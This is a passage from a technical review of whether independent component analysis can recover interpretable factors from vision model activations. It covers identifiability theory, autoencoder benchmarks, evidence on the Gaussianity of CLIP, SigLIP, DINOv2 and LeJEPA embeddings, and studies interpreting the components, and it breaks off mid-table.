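- The process that turns factors into data is smooth, loses no information and hardly distorts distances.
- The decoder hardly distorts distances either.
- The network is flexible enough to represent the true factors, and it rebuilds its input perfectly.
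- ICA converges as in the second theorem.

Applying whitening and ICA to the encoder's output then recovers the factors up to order and sign, with an error that depends on the amount of distortion.

A white square sliding across a black frame is a simple case that meets the condition on distances. Each small step turns a thin strip of pixels white on one side and an equal strip black on the other, so equal steps change the image by equal amounts wherever the square is. If the square can also change size, this no longer holds exactly, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one. When the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest, distances can be off by a factor of two, far more than the bound allows.

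### Testing it on plain autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues tested the third theorem on four image datasets with known factors. Shapes3D shows simple coloured objects, Falcor3D shows a computer-generated living room, Isaac3D shows a computer-generated kitchen, and MPI3D contains photographs of a real robotics setup. They trained plain autoencoders, varying only the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and ran ICA on the latents, the compressed numbers that represent each image. These autoencoders had none of the special features that disentanglement models use to try to give each factor its own latent.

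The main score is modularity, which is highest when each latent encodes only one factor. The ± figures are standard errors over three training runs.

| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.14 | 0.41 ± 0.11 |
| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.12 | 0.68 ± 0.09 | 0.64 ± 0.17 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
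| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| BioAE | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| VQ-VAE with weight decay | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

On Shapes3D, ICA more than doubles the plain autoencoder's score and clearly beats β-VAE, β-TCVAE and BioAE. On Falcor3D and Isaac3D, it improves the autoencoder's score a lot, but the margins of error are too wide to rank it against those three. The last two rows show models that restrict the latents to a limited set of values. Nelson and colleagues report these only in an appendix, where both score higher than ICA on every dataset. So ICA brings a plain autoencoder roughly level with some specialised models, but it is not the best method available.

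ICA had almost no effect on MPI3D, the only dataset of real photographs. Some autoencoder runs had probably not stored the factors in a usable form, which may be part of the reason, because a rotation cannot restore missing information. A second score, explicitness, measures how much information about the factors the latents contain, and on MPI3D it was 0.66 with a standard error of 0.28. On a third score, compactness, which is high when each factor occupies only one latent, ICA averaged 0.40 across the datasets, against 0.59 for β-TCVAE. ICA's components tend to carry one factor each, but several may carry the same factor.

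The test was also easier for ICA than real use would be. Nelson and colleagues used the known factors to choose the best training settings, as they did for the competing models, which is impossible for a network whose factors are unknown. They also departed from the theorem by skipping whitening, because the autoencoders had twice as many latents as factors and whitening would have amplified the noise in the unused latents.

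The factors in these datasets are mostly properties such as position and size, which take evenly spaced values about equally often. Their distributions are flat, so ICA probably found them by their negative kurtosis. In language models, the interpretable components were mostly sparse, meaning rarely active but strong when active. The theory covers both cases, but success with flat factors does not show that ICA would find sparse ones in a vision model.

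### What fails in photographs

Independence is the most doubtful assumption for ordinary photographs. Boats usually appear on water and cows on grass, so object and background are correlated. ICA constrains its components to be uncorrelated, so no pair of them can match "boat" and "water" exactly.

The more strongly two factors are correlated, the less closely uncorrelated components can match them. If the factors have a correlation of 0.5, each component in the closest uncorrelated pair correlates at 0.97 with its intended factor and at 0.26 with the other. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9, those values become 0.85 and 0.53, so each component is a blend of the two. These are the best possible values, and ICA may produce different components, such as one for harbour scenes and another for whatever distinguishes boats from water within them. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier work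 by Träuble and others, who found that methods based on independence become unreliable when the true factors are correlated.

ICA can return the same components in every training run even when the factors are correlated, because the second theorem does not assume independence. For example, a harbour component could appear in every run. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the components match separate factors in the world.

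Perfect reconstruction is just as unrealistic for most vision models. Classifiers and contrastive encoders do not reconstruct their input. Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, but they cannot reconstruct those parts exactly, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their third theorem does not cover this case. They still applied the recipe to a masked autoencoder for microscopy images, and it helped with a practical task.

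Photographs also violate the conditions on how factors turn into pixels. A ball hidden behind a sofa can move without changing the picture, so the picture does not determine where the ball is. Turning the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, while repainting a distant car changes only a few. Some factors do not fit on a single axis. An object's orientation returns to its starting point after a full turn, so a network may represent it as a loop, which needs at least two dimensions. Reizinger and colleagues left such factors out of their tests for this reason. A photograph may well have more factors than the layer has dimensions, in which case ICA cannot give each factor its own component.

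The theory therefore gives a reasonable case for trying ICA on vision models, but a much weaker case for treating its components as the true factors. Even getting the same components every time requires clearly non-Gaussian activations, and some recent training methods deliberately push representations towards a Gaussian distribution. Unlike most of the other assumptions, non-Gaussianity is easy to check by measuring the activations.

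## Are the representations of vision models non-Gaussian?

Most measurements come from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained by contrastive learning to match photographs with their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, its embedding, and the other does the same for text. Researchers have also measured SigLIP, a similar Google model trained with a different loss, and DINOv2, a Meta encoder trained on images alone. Several groups have described CLIP's embeddings as close to Gaussian. If they were Gaussian in every direction, the ICA rotation would be arbitrary.

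### The evidence for a bell curve

Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined the embeddings of 5,000 photographs and their captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They used a CLIP model with 512 dimensions and took the embeddings before they were normalized to length one. Images and captions lie in separate thin shells, each shaped like a tilted ellipsoid and well away from the origin. Two coordinates are enough to tell every image from every caption. ICA fitted to both together would therefore probably find a very non-Gaussian direction with two peaks that only separates images from captions. Within each kind, the coordinates that Levi and Gilboa plotted have smooth histograms with a single peak.

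A normal distribution in 512 dimensions also puts nearly all of its points in a thin shell, so the shells look like support for the Gaussian view. But Levi and Gilboa whitened the embeddings and found the shells far too thick. The lengths of whitened Gaussian vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.71, whereas those of the images had one of about 4 and those of the captions 4.6. That is roughly six times too wide. (They put it at eight to nine times because they compared with 0.5, which is the variance.)

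They call the normal distribution "a crude approximation" and suggest some log-concave distribution instead, which has a single peak and tails no heavier than exponential. If the representations followed such a distribution, no direction could behave like a rare on-off feature. However, histograms of ordinary coordinates cannot rule out such features in other directions.

In *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions* (2025), Betser, Levi and Gilboa treated whitened CLIP embeddings as normally distributed and used their squared length to estimate how likely an image or caption is. To justify this, they ran two standard normality tests on each of the 768 coordinates of a larger CLIP model, with 5,000 embeddings split into 20 groups of 250. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) reports that 98.3% of the image coordinates and 90.1% of the caption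 coordinates passed one of these, the Anderson–Darling test, and more than 99% of both passed the other.

A year later, Betser, Gofer and colleagues offered a theoretical reason in *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026). InfoNCE, the contrastive loss behind CLIP and many other encoders, trains a network to pick out an input's true partner from a batch using only the angles between embeddings. Zhao, Chen and colleagues explain in *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) that with very many non-matching examples, the loss is lowest when partners have the same embedding and the embeddings spread evenly over a sphere. According to their summary of Betser and colleagues' result, low-dimensional projections of such embeddings become Gaussian as the number of embedding dimensions grows, under assumptions about alignment and concentration.

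When points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, their coordinates along any direction nearly follow a bell curve, which is a classical result. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to one, but with hundreds of coordinates this barely restricts any single one. In d dimensions, the excess kurtosis along any direction is −6/(d+2), or about −0.008 when d is 768, compared with 0 for a Gaussian.

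### Why ordinary coordinates prove little

Ahnouch and Elaachak reply that the Diaconis–Freedman effect makes the coordinates of almost any high-dimensional data near-normal, even when the data are highly structured.

*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) calculates the optimal contrastive representation for simple augmentations, which is non-Gaussian. Each entry is an image's power at one spatial frequency, divided by the average power at that frequency. For large images whose statistics are the same everywhere, any two entries are nearly independent. Each entry is the squared magnitude of a complex normal variable, so it follows an exponential distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 6.

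Multiplying this representation by any orthogonal matrix gives one that is just as good. With a hundred frequencies, the excess kurtosis along a random direction averages only about 0.2. A network could therefore reach the optimum with coordinates that look almost normal, and ICA could in principle still recover the separate frequencies. (Torralba and Weiss simplify the loss by assuming that the representation is Gaussian, although this optimum is not.)

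Ahnouch and Elaachak also repeated the tests on whitened CLIP and matched ten of the twelve published figures to within 5%. They found that the high pass rates depended on the small groups. The excess kurtosis at which an Anderson–Darling test typically rejects a coordinate shrinks as the group grows, and by their approximation the group size needed is

216 / (excess kurtosis)²

The image coordinates had an average excess kurtosis of 0.44, which takes a group of about 1,100 embeddings to detect. When all 5,000 embeddings were tested as one group, 26.4% of the image coordinates and 2.6% of the caption coordinates passed the test for Gaussianity, compared with 96.4% for Gaussian data.

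The published comparison of lengths also used the wrong theoretical standard deviation for the images. It gave 3.96, close to the measured 3.94, but the correct value for a normal distribution is 0.71. The 3.96 was calculated from the measured average length. Whitening forces the average squared length to equal the number of dimensions, so this calculation will match the measured standard deviation whatever the distribution. The error matters because a cut-off that should flag 1% of images under the Gaussian model flags 31%.

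The argument from InfoNCE also doesn't determine how the embeddings' lengths are distributed, because the loss depends only on angles. When Ahnouch and Elaachak multiplied every embedding in a batch by its own random factor, the standard deviation of the lengths rose from 0.67 to 140.4, but the loss stayed at 35.766749. Any proof that the full vectors are Gaussian therefore has to assume something about their lengths.

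### Data compared with matched clones

Ahnouch and Elaachak built two artificial copies of each dataset to measure what means and covariances don't capture. The Gaussian clone is normally distributed with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings. The spherical clone also matches the distribution of the embeddings' lengths after whitening, but its whitened vectors point in random directions. For both the real data and the clones, they learned the whitening from one half and measured the other.

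The table shows the average excess kurtosis for the 768-dimensional CLIP model. The encoder's own axes are its original output coordinates, and the principal axes are the directions that PCA returns.

| | Real data | Gaussian clone | Spherical clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, encoder's own axes | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Images, principal axes | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Captions, encoder's own axes | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
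| Captions, principal axes | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

Neither clone matches the data. A spherical cloud must have the same kurtosis in both sets of axes, and the real embeddings don't. Their whitened lengths also depend on direction. The more closely an embedding lines up with the leading principal axis, the shorter its whitened vector tends to be, with a correlation of −0.45. In both clones this correlation is close to zero.

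All six encoders tested on the same 5,000 images showed the same pattern. The last column gives the standard deviation of the whitened lengths divided by the same quantity for a Gaussian clone.

| Encoder | Kurtosis, own axes | Kurtosis, principal axes | Spread of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 5.9× |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 0.01 | 1.52 | 6.3× |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-2B data) | −0.01 | 1.44 | 6.6× |
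| CLIP ViT-B/32 (DataComp data) | −0.01 | 1.49 | 6.6× |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 7.6× |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 6.4× |

The non-Gaussianity does not come from InfoNCE or from training on captions, since SigLIP uses a different loss and DINOv2 was trained without text.

The two kurtosis columns differ because of where the heavy tails are. In the larger CLIP model, the strongest 95 of the 768 principal directions carry 66% of the variance, and the heavy tails lie mostly in the rest. An output coordinate mixes both. If the strong part is normal and independent of the weak part, the weak part's kurtosis is multiplied by the square of its share of the variance, 0.34² or about 0.12, which leaves a kurtosis of about 0.05. Whitening gives the weak directions the same variance as the strong ones. ICA works on the whitened data, so near-zero kurtosis on a network's own units is no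 reason to skip it.

### One scale for every direction

The positive values on the principal axes look encouraging, but most of this kurtosis can arise without any special direction. Suppose that each input has its own overall scale, so that its score along any direction is

y = √S · g

where g is a standard normal number that differs from direction to direction, and S is a positive number that is the same for all directions of one input. S is independent of g and has mean one and variance V. The average of g⁴ is 3 and the average of S² is 1 + V, so the excess kurtosis of y is

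3(1 + V) − 3 = 3V

The excess kurtosis is the same in every direction. In the earlier example, where half the activations were twice as long as the rest, V is 0.36 and the excess kurtosis is about 1.1. The cloud of points is perfectly round, with a dense core and a wide, thin halo, so rotating it changes nothing. ICA would still return a full set of components with heavy tails, but they would be arbitrary. This makes such data easier to mistake for real structure than Gaussian noise, which can be recognized by its excess kurtosis near zero.

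Ahnouch and Elaachak found that real encoders have such a scale. They divided the weak principal directions into two halves and measured how much of each image's squared whitened length fell into each. For the larger CLIP model, the two amounts had a correlation of 0.76 across images, compared with −0.08 in the Gaussian clone. From this correlation and the spread of the lengths, they estimated V and predicted the kurtosis along the weak directions:

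| | Predicted by the scale (3V) | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, captions | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, images | 0.94 | 1.37 |
| SigLIP, images | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2, images | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The scale accounts for all of the measured kurtosis for DINOv2 and at least two thirds of it in every other row. Ahnouch and Elaachak attribute the rest to scales that vary within each half.

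The scale is large for unusual images, and the whitened length has an average rank correlation of 0.80 with an image's distance from its 20 nearest neighbours. But the scale is a property of the whole image, not of any particular direction. It could also mislead anyone who labels components by their top examples, because the same few unusual images would tend to appear at the extremes of many components.

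Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for judging the kurtosis of a direction in a vision model. In whitened data with d dimensions, the average excess kurtosis over all directions depends only on the lengths R of the whitened vectors:

3 × (mean(R⁴) / (d(d + 2)) − 1)

For the larger CLIP model, the lengths have a mean of 27.4 and a standard deviation of 3.9, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 0.23, close to the 0.25 measured in the spherical clone. A component with an excess kurtosis of 0.25 would be no more non-Gaussian than a typical random direction.

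Even this average is too low a baseline for a fitted component. ICA searches for the most non-Gaussian directions, and in a finite sample some directions will exceed the average by chance even when the distribution is spherically symmetric. A fair test would also fit ICA to the spherical clone and count only how much more non-Gaussian the real components are than the clone's.

### What removing the lengths does

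Scaling every activation to length one before whitening, as Liu and Han did, makes little difference for these encoders. Before scaling, the lengths of the larger CLIP model's embeddings vary by only about 4%, which alone would produce an excess kurtosis of about 0.02.

The shared scale depends on the proportion of an embedding that lies outside the strongest directions, and dividing the whole vector by its length doesn't change that proportion. When Ahnouch and Elaachak divided the embeddings by their lengths, the ranking of images by whitened length stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation between the two halves of the weak directions stayed at 0.88.

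Dividing each point by its length after whitening would work better. All the points would then lie on one sphere, and the average excess kurtosis over all directions would be about −0.008 in 768 dimensions. This would remove a scale that all directions share, but not scales that differ between groups of directions. In the smaller CLIP model, Ahnouch and Elaachak estimate that the scales of the two halves have a correlation of only 0.42, so a good deal of the variation in scale would remain.

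In *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) whiten CLIP embeddings and then scale them to length one. They argue that the resulting embeddings form clusters, each gathered around its own direction and corresponding to a recognisable concept. When they used a mixture of such clusters to detect unfamiliar inputs, the share missed fell from 68% to 48% on MS-COCO. This improvement is only indirect evidence about the shape of the data. But if the clusters are real, only a few images would have large values along a direction pointing at a small cluster, and ICA looks for directions of this kind.

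None of these studies fitted ICA to a vision encoder and reported the kurtosis of the directions it found. The values on principal axes are not a substitute, because PCA chooses directions by variance, so a principal axis may blend many features and have a much lower kurtosis than any of them. They also aren't comparable to Liu and Han's figures for language models, which are for directions that ICA chose for their non-Gaussianity.

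The measurements also cover only the final embedding, with one vector per image. Interpretability researchers often care more about earlier layers and individual patches, where the distributions could be quite different.

### Encoders trained towards a Gaussian

Some newer encoders are explicitly trained to produce embeddings with a Gaussian distribution. The best known is LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), a joint-embedding predictive architecture. These architectures learn by making the embedding of one view of an image predictable from the embedding of another. An encoder could meet this goal by giving every image the same embedding, so these methods need something to prevent that.

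LeJEPA prevents representation collapse with a loss term called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization). SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto many random directions and penalises any difference between the distribution of scores along each direction and a standard normal. If the scores were standard normal along every direction, the embeddings would be exactly Gaussian, with equal variance in all directions. ICA would then have no non-Gaussian directions to find in that layer, though earlier layers could still be non-Gaussian.

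Zhao and colleagues show that an idealised LeJEPA has the same optimal directions as InfoNCE, spread evenly over the sphere. VICReg, an older method of this kind, has a less strict target. It constrains only variances and correlations, so its optimum also allows embeddings with a single non-zero coordinate. If each coordinate is the non-zero one equally often, each has an excess kurtosis of d − 3, or 765 in 768 dimensions. Real VICReg encoders need not look like this, but their training objective allows very non-Gaussian axes.

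There is a theoretical reason to want Gaussian embeddings. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world whose hidden factors z are independent and normally distributed. The second view of a scene has the factors

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. They proved that if the embeddings are exactly Gaussian and the two views agree as closely as possible, the network has recovered z up to a rotation or reflection.

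The proof splits each coordinate of the embedding into a part that is linear in the factors, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between the two views, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. Since ρ is less than one, any nonlinear part lowers the agreement between the views, so the best embedding is purely linear. Because the embeddings must also be Gaussian with equal variance, this linear map can only be a rotation or reflection.

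Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Among worlds with independent factors, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, only those with Gaussian factors guarantee that every optimal embedding is linear. With other factors, an optimal embedding may transform each one nonlinearly. LeJEPA's guarantee therefore holds for exactly the factors that ICA cannot separate afterwards.

### Finding the rotation another way

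The distribution of the embeddings cannot reveal the rotation, so Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, use the images instead. If one factor moves an object on the left of the picture and another moves one on the right, each factor affects pixels on only one side, while a mixture of the two affects pixels on both.

At each of a sample of images, DSReg first uses regression over the image's nearest neighbours to estimate how the pixels, or simple features of them, change with each coordinate of the embedding. It then rotates the coordinates to make these effects as sparse as possible, in practice by minimising the sum of their absolute sizes. Zheng and colleagues proved that an exact version, which minimises the number of non-zero effects, finds the individual factors if no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables and effects do not cancel by coincidence.

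They tested several rotations on artificial data with Gaussian factors. They scored each rotation by the average correlation between each factor and its matching coordinate, which is one when every coordinate matches a single factor.

| Rotation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 ± 0.03 |
| Random | 0.64 ± 0.03 |
| PCA | 0.62 ± 0.04 |
| FastICA | 0.64 ± 0.05 |
| DSReg | 0.90 ± 0.05 |

FastICA did no better than a random rotation, even though a linear fit on all the coordinates together recovered the factors perfectly.

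Zheng and colleagues then trained encoders on rendered images with eight factors. DSReg raised the score from 0.63 to 0.96 on one set and from 0.59 to 0.96 on another, while FastICA left the factors nearly as mixed as before. The embeddings were slightly non-Gaussian, but the components FastICA found did not correspond to the factors, so slight non-Gaussianity need not be meaningful. These tests are weaker evidence about photographs, because the true factors in them were Gaussian, and ICA has a better chance if a photograph's factors are rare and selective.

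### Does the training reach its target?

In practice, LeJEPA's embeddings are far from Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, first tested how easily non-Gaussian embeddings can get a low SIGReg penalty. They took batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined each batch to a smaller subspace, and adjusted the embeddings to minimize the penalty. Batches that filled only 48 dimensions got lower penalties than Gaussian ones. Even with 32 dimensions, 90% of the batches passed as Gaussian. Projecting onto more random directions did not help SIGReg detect these batches, but using larger batches did.

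They then measured the participation ratio of the embeddings of a LeJEPA encoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. This ratio is the effective number of dimensions over which the variance is spread. It equals (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The ratio would be 64 if the variance were spread evenly, but it was 22.6 after 40 rounds of training and 40.0 after 200.

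ICA cannot use uneven variance, because whitening removes it. More importantly, Das and Chaudhari found that the length and direction of an embedding are strongly linked in LeJEPA, whereas they would be independent in a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Images near the centre of their class have longer embeddings than ambiguous images.

This is because the other half of LeJEPA's objective penalises disagreement between views of the same image, and this penalty grows with the square of the embedding's length. Minimising the penalty gives short embeddings to the images whose views disagree most, so the two halves of the objective conflict.

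Das and Chaudhari also replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths and directions when training encoders on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A simple classifier on top of the encoder reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for SIGReg. With an extra penalty that pushed lengths and directions towards independence, it reached 80.0%. If other developers follow these results, future encoders of this type may be less Gaussian than LeJEPA's original target.

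That would not necessarily let ICA find more. Das and Chaudhari studied variances and lengths and did not look for selective directions. A representation length that depends on how typical the image is resembles the shared scale in CLIP and DINOv2. It can produce heavy tails even if no direction responds to one recognisable thing.

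## What do the components of vision models respond to?

A heavy-tailed direction might respond to zebras or merely to odd photographs, and its kurtosis doesn't show which. To find out, someone has to look at the images with the strongest scores, or change the score and see how the output changes. Researchers have done both for image networks since 2018, mostly on a small scale, and have found components for edges, colours, object classes and positions in the picture. None of these studies includes a human audit like Liu and Han's.

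### Pictures that excite one unit

The first study, Sadeghi's *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), applied ICA to pictures rather than activations. Sadeghi tested whether single units of VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, respond to one thing or several. For each unit, Sadeghi ran ICA with eight components on the 100 patches of ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly, then displayed the eight resulting patterns. A unit counted as single-faceted if its patterns looked alike and multi-faceted if they differed.

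Units that respond to only a few object classes gave patterns with fairly clear shapes, while units that respond to many classes gave blurred patterns that did not resemble each other. Sadeghi also found that units become more specialised in deeper layers, but did so by counting the classes among each unit's top images, not by using ICA.

This is close to Bell and Sejnowski's analysis of photographs, restricted to the pictures that one unit responds to most strongly. The components can show that a unit responds to several different things. But they are patterns of pixels, not directions in the network's activation space, so they cannot replace the unit with something easier to interpret.

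### Edges and colours in the first layers

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) applied ICA to activations in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, to find tuning dimensions automatically. A tuning dimension is a neuroscience term for a property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge, that explains much of how a group of neurons responds. Neuroscientists usually find these properties through years of trial and error.

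They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activation at one random position in each. For each component, they took 32 evenly spaced scores between the lowest and highest observed, converted each score back into an activation, and adjusted an artificial image until it produced that activation at every position. The row of images shows what changes as the component's score increases. Because converting a score back uses the component's column of A, the images show the pattern the component adds to the activation, not necessarily the inputs that give it a high score.

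The first test used an artificial layer of 28 filters, each detecting stripes of a particular frequency, angle and phase (where the light and dark bands fall), so the properties to be found were known in advance. ICA found all three, with either three or six components. PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, possibly because its directions have to be perpendicular. Two other methods found none of the three: non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations from patterns that can only be added together, and locally linear embedding, which looks for curved surfaces in the data.

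Based on an earlier study of InceptionV1's individual units, Dey and colleagues expected its components to respond to seven properties: the frequency, angle and phase of stripes, and four colour contrasts. With 16 components per layer, ICA found all seven in each of the first two layers. PCA found five in the first layer and six in the second, and missed the contrast between green and red in both.

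The comparison with PCA is encouraging but rests on a weak measure. Dey and colleagues judged the images by eye, already knew what they were looking for, and warn of confirmation bias. Their list of properties also came from single units, so the test can show that ICA recovers familiar features but not that it finds features that can't be seen in single units. They stopped after two layers because later layers have at least 192 units, a person needs about two minutes to interpret each component, and nobody had a clear list of properties to expect there.

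### Images with known factors

Computer-generated images let researchers replace the human judge with a score. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional classifier on Shapes3D, the set of images of simple coloured objects that Nelson and colleagues also used. The classifier sorted the images into eight classes defined by object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. They ran ICA with six components on a layer with six units, the same as the number of factors that vary in the images.

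Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when each component predicts exactly one factor and each factor has only one component. To test the effect of correlation, they chose training images in which floor and wall colour tended to go together. The correlations in the table are approximate and were calculated from their sampling rule.

| Directions | Independent factors | Correlation about 0.8 | About 0.9 | About 0.95 |
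|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| PCA | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| ICA | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

When the factors are independent, ICA scores more than twice as high as the single units and clearly beats everything else. This is the best direct evidence that ICA can recover the factors in a classifier, which Nelson and colleagues' third theorem does not cover. Leemann and colleagues attribute the result to training, which clusters the images and makes the activations very non-Gaussian.

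When two of the six factors, both colours, have a correlation of about 0.8, ICA's score drops by half and falls below PCA's. Requiring uncorrelated components doesn't fully explain this drop. The other four factors were not correlated, and the best uncorrelated pair of components would still have a correlation of about 0.89 with the two colours they match. ICA probably settled on a different rotation, although the network may also have represented the factors less cleanly. At a correlation of 0.95, the score recovers somewhat, which Leemann and colleagues attribute to the two colours starting to behave like a single factor.

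The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, disjoint mechanism analysis. Like DSReg, it doesn't use the distribution of the scores. It searches for directions that depend on separate parts of the picture, so correlation hardly affects it.

Correlations of this kind are common. In one example, a ResNet50 misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern because most of its training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. Explaining this mistake requires separate directions for darkness and jack-o'-lanterns, but ICA is least reliable when the two are correlated.

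Leemann and colleagues also applied ICA to four kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), including the β-VAE, each trained on images with three different pairs of moderately correlated factors. ICA raised the score in two of the twelve cases, left it about the same in three and lowered it in seven. The largest drop was from 0.71 to 0.34. These models are already trained to give each factor its own latent, so a further rotation can easily lower the score. Training also pushes their latents towards a Gaussian distribution, which leaves little of the non-Gaussian structure that ICA relies on.

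Their only test on real photographs used a ResNet50 trained to recognise 200 bird species. They looked for 30 concepts in its 512-dimensional embedding and compared them with properties that people had annotated, such as "primary color: white". ICA and PCA both had trouble matching the annotations, and disjoint mechanism analysis usually came closer. Bird species are a hard case for ICA because the colours of wings, heads and bellies are correlated in complicated ways. The annotations are also incomplete, so a component could respond to a real property that nobody had annotated.

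### Object classes in the last layer

The largest test on photographs is in Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira's *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023). They ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of its 1,000 classes, through five image networks: a CLIP vision transformer, ResMLP-12, Swin-S, ResNet-18 and a small RegNet. They fitted ICA to the layer just before each network's output, with one component per dimension, which gave between 368 and 768 components per network.

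To interpret a component, researchers averaged its scores over each class and took the five classes with the highest averages. They then picked three photographs from each and plotted the scores of all the chosen photographs on 100 components. The photographs chosen for a component scored high on it and low on most others. The same plot for PCA was less clear.

Part of this pattern comes from choosing photographs from each component's top classes, which score high on the component whatever it is. But PCA had the same advantage, so the difference between the two plots is evidence that ICA finds more selective directions. A bigger problem is that ranking by ImageNet class can reveal only components that follow those classes. A component for side lighting or for objects near the left edge would still get a misleading list of five classes.

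Yamagiwa and colleagues quantified interpretability only for word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for words, and not for images. They took the top five words on each component, added a word that didn't belong, and measured how clearly it stood apart from the rest. ICA scored 1.57, against 1.13 for PCA and 1.26 for varimax, an older rotation method. They were mainly interested in whether components from different networks match, and found that many do.

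### An automatic score

A few months later, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) proposed an automatic score for directions in image networks. The score measures how similar the five images that most strongly activate a direction are to each other. It uses LPIPS, which compares two pictures by their activations in a separate image network and approximates how similar they look to people.

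Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against another group's large experiment. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it. A simple model that chose by LPIPS agreed with people moderately well for the early layers of a ResNet50 (an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where chance is 0.5) but less well for later ones. Klindt's team therefore concentrated on an early layer with 256 units, in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs. They averaged each unit's activation over all positions in the image.

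They included ICA only as a baseline, along with PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation. They favoured K-means clustering, which divides the activations into groups and treats the centre of each group as a direction. K-means had the highest average score, −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. ICA scored lower than K-means, but the margin is hard to interpret because the units are arbitrary and they plotted ICA's scores without giving an average.

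The comparison may also favour clustering. In follow-up analyses, Klindt and colleagues ranked images by their distance from a cluster's centre. If they did the same for the main score, a cluster's top images are alike in all 256 dimensions, whereas an ICA component's top images need to be alike only in their value for that component. Two photographs can share a strong vertical edge and differ in everything else, which would lower the score of a good edge component. Clusters also beat single units in untrained versions of the network, so a high score partly reflects the photographs, not only what the network has learned.

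Klindt and colleagues then analyzed three brain datasets: the responses of 449 sites in the macaque visual cortex to 1,379 images, the responses of 159 neurons in a face area to 2,100 faces, and brain scans of eight people who looked at thousands of photographs. In all three, clusters gave more interpretable results than single neurons or scan points. They did not run ICA on any of these datasets, so the results support the general idea that interpretable directions combine several neurons, but not ICA in particular.

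### Visual tokens in three models

The most detailed study of ICA components in a current vision model is *Beyond the Vocabulary*, from November 2026. It covers vision-language models, most of which connect an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns each region of the picture into a visual token, and the visual tokens then pass through the same layers as words do. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues fitted ICA to the visual tokens in every layer of three such language models.

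Researchers often interpret these tokens with the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one and lists the words it would make most likely. Earlier work found that this gives sensible words for visual tokens in the middle and later layers. But the logit lens measures an activation only along a fixed set of directions, one for each entry in the vocabulary, so it will miss position or colour if the model represents them along directions that match no word. For example, a token from the top left corner of a photograph may not make the word "left" more likely, and the most likely words for a black shoe and a black cat may be "shoe" and "cat" rather than "black". ICA doesn't use the vocabulary, so it can find directions that match no word if the scores along them are non-Gaussian.

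Kitano and colleagues took their photographs from the validation set of MS-COCO, where people have outlined the objects and named their categories. They kept the 74 categories whose names appear in at least ten captions and drew ten photographs for each, 740 in all. The models saw each photograph without any text. (In these models a question normally comes after the image, so it could not have changed the visual tokens anyway.)

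| Model | Layers | Units per layer | Visual tokens per image | Visual tokens per fit |
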